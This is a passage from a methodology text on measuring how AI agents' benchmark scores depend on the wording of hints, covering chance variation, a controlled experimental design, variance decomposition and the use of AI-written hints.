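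Running identical prompts twice shows how much results change by chance. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two models twice on more than 200 puzzles without hints. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, although 9 to 13 puzzles switched from right to wrong and a similar number switched the other way. On a separate group of puzzles, removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by 10.5 points, a net loss of 4 puzzles out of 38. If these puzzles switched by chance as often as the others, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 2, so the effect is probably real. For Claude Opus 5.5, the loss was 6 puzzles out of 40, which is stronger evidence.

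Some hint effects are large enough to show in very few trials. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent has to obtain parts and produce lamps. A hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them raised the agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. Over five starting conditions, the 95% interval ran from 0.0 to 2.6 lamps for unhinted trials and from 7.4 to 11.2 for hinted ones. Because the effect of a hint can be this large, a sample big enough to detect it may still be far too small to show whether the hint's wording matters.

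Searching for the best wording creates a further bias. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that a robot control model succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" and 6% when told to "turn on the stove". With 50 runs per phrase, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but it is one of the largest in the study. With smaller samples, the best result can be luck. If an evaluator tries ten equally good wordings on Agent A, with ten runs each, the highest-scoring one will average about 43%, nearly twice the true rate, so the evaluator has to test it on new runs.

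### A design for measuring robustness

An evaluator who wants to know how far a help score depends on wording could use the following conditions for each agent and task, in random order and with the same token budget:

- **No hint:** 50 runs with the standard task description.
- **Correct hints:** two writers receive the same list of facts and work independently. Each writes five versions, and the agent attempts the task 20 times with each of the ten texts.
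- **Irrelevant hint:** 50 runs with a text of the same length and layout that contains nothing useful.
- **Wrong hint:** 50 runs with a plausible text that points to the wrong place.

The irrelevant hint shows how much of an improvement comes from simply receiving a message, as the placebo did in the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The wrong hint shows whether the agent checks advice against what it finds. An agent that follows wrong hints as readily as correct ones may look very capable with a reliable helper but do badly with an unreliable one.

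The evaluator has to test the wrong hint from a starting point where the agent sometimes succeeds. Agent A succeeds unaided only 2.2% of the time, so a further drop would be too small to detect. If the evaluator completes steps 1 and 2 first, A succeeds 24% of the time, and a wrong hint about step 4 could noticeably reduce that rate. The no-hint and irrelevant-hint runs used for comparison have to start from the same state.

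The design takes 350 runs per agent and task, or about $3,500 at $10 per run. Repeating it with several agents and tasks allows the evaluator to divide the variance of the results, which is the square of their standard deviation, into five parts:

total variance = agent + task + wording + interaction + run-to-run noise

The agent part is the difference in ability that the evaluator wants to measure. The task part arises because some tasks are harder than others for every agent. The wording part arises because some versions of a hint work better than others for every agent. The evaluator can divide the wording part further into differences between the two writers and differences between each writer's own versions. Interaction occurs when one agent does unusually well or badly with a particular task or wording. Run-to-run noise is the variation that remains when the agent, task and wording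 all stay the same.

Observed differences between wordings always include some chance variation, which the evaluator has to subtract. Suppose Agent A succeeds in 6, 10, 12 and 16 of 50 runs with four wordings. The success rates range from 12% to 32%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 5.9 points for wording, so wording and chance contribute about equally. This estimate is uncertain, because four equally good wordings would produce a spread at least as large as the observed one about 11% of the time.

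The division also shows how to allocate runs among wordings. Suppose the true success rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points around 22%. With 200 runs of one wording, the standard error of the estimated average is 8.5 points. Almost all of that error comes from the choice of wording, so more runs with the same wording would barely reduce it. If the evaluator spreads the 200 runs across ten wordings instead, the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

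A comparison of two agents depends more on whether they respond differently to a hint's wording than on how good the wording is in general. If both agents act on an awkward hint half the time, A succeeds in 12% of runs and B in 1.1%, so A is still about ten times as likely to succeed. If A ignores the hint and B always follows it, both succeed in 2.2% of runs.

### Standardised and AI-written hints

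Giving every agent the same prewritten hints removes differences between hint writers and makes a test repeatable. It does not show whether the agents would get the same scores, or even rank in the same order, if the hints were worded differently. If the wording suits one model, every evaluator who uses it will reproduce that bias. Published hints may also enter the training data of later models, which would then have an advantage unrelated to the help they receive during the test.

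Using AI to write hints makes it cheap to test many wordings. The robot study spent $7.25 on writing and checking about 2,000 rewordings. A model can also follow a fixed style more consistently than a group of people. *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) used GPT-4o to write hints from failed runs under rules about length, form and structure, such as that each hint must be an instruction. Software then removed near-duplicates. These hints were general advice for similar tasks, so hints about one target would need an extra rule about which facts to include.

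The model that writes the hints could bias the results in favour of agents from the same company, because Beliaev's results with partial solutions suggest that an agent may do worse with text in a style unlike its own. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a writing model that is not among those tested, as the study of reworded requests did, or measure it by using two writing models from different companies. A writing model may also misstate a technical detail or reveal more of the solution than the evaluator intended, so a person who knows the solution still has to check the facts.

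A sensible compromise is to keep the facts in each hint the same while varying the wording. An expert lists the facts each hint should contain, two models write several versions, and another expert rejects any version that adds or omits a fact. The evaluator then reports the average success rate and the spread across versions. This would make information levels and hint ladders less dependent on wording, but it would not help with expert bits, which involve no hint text.
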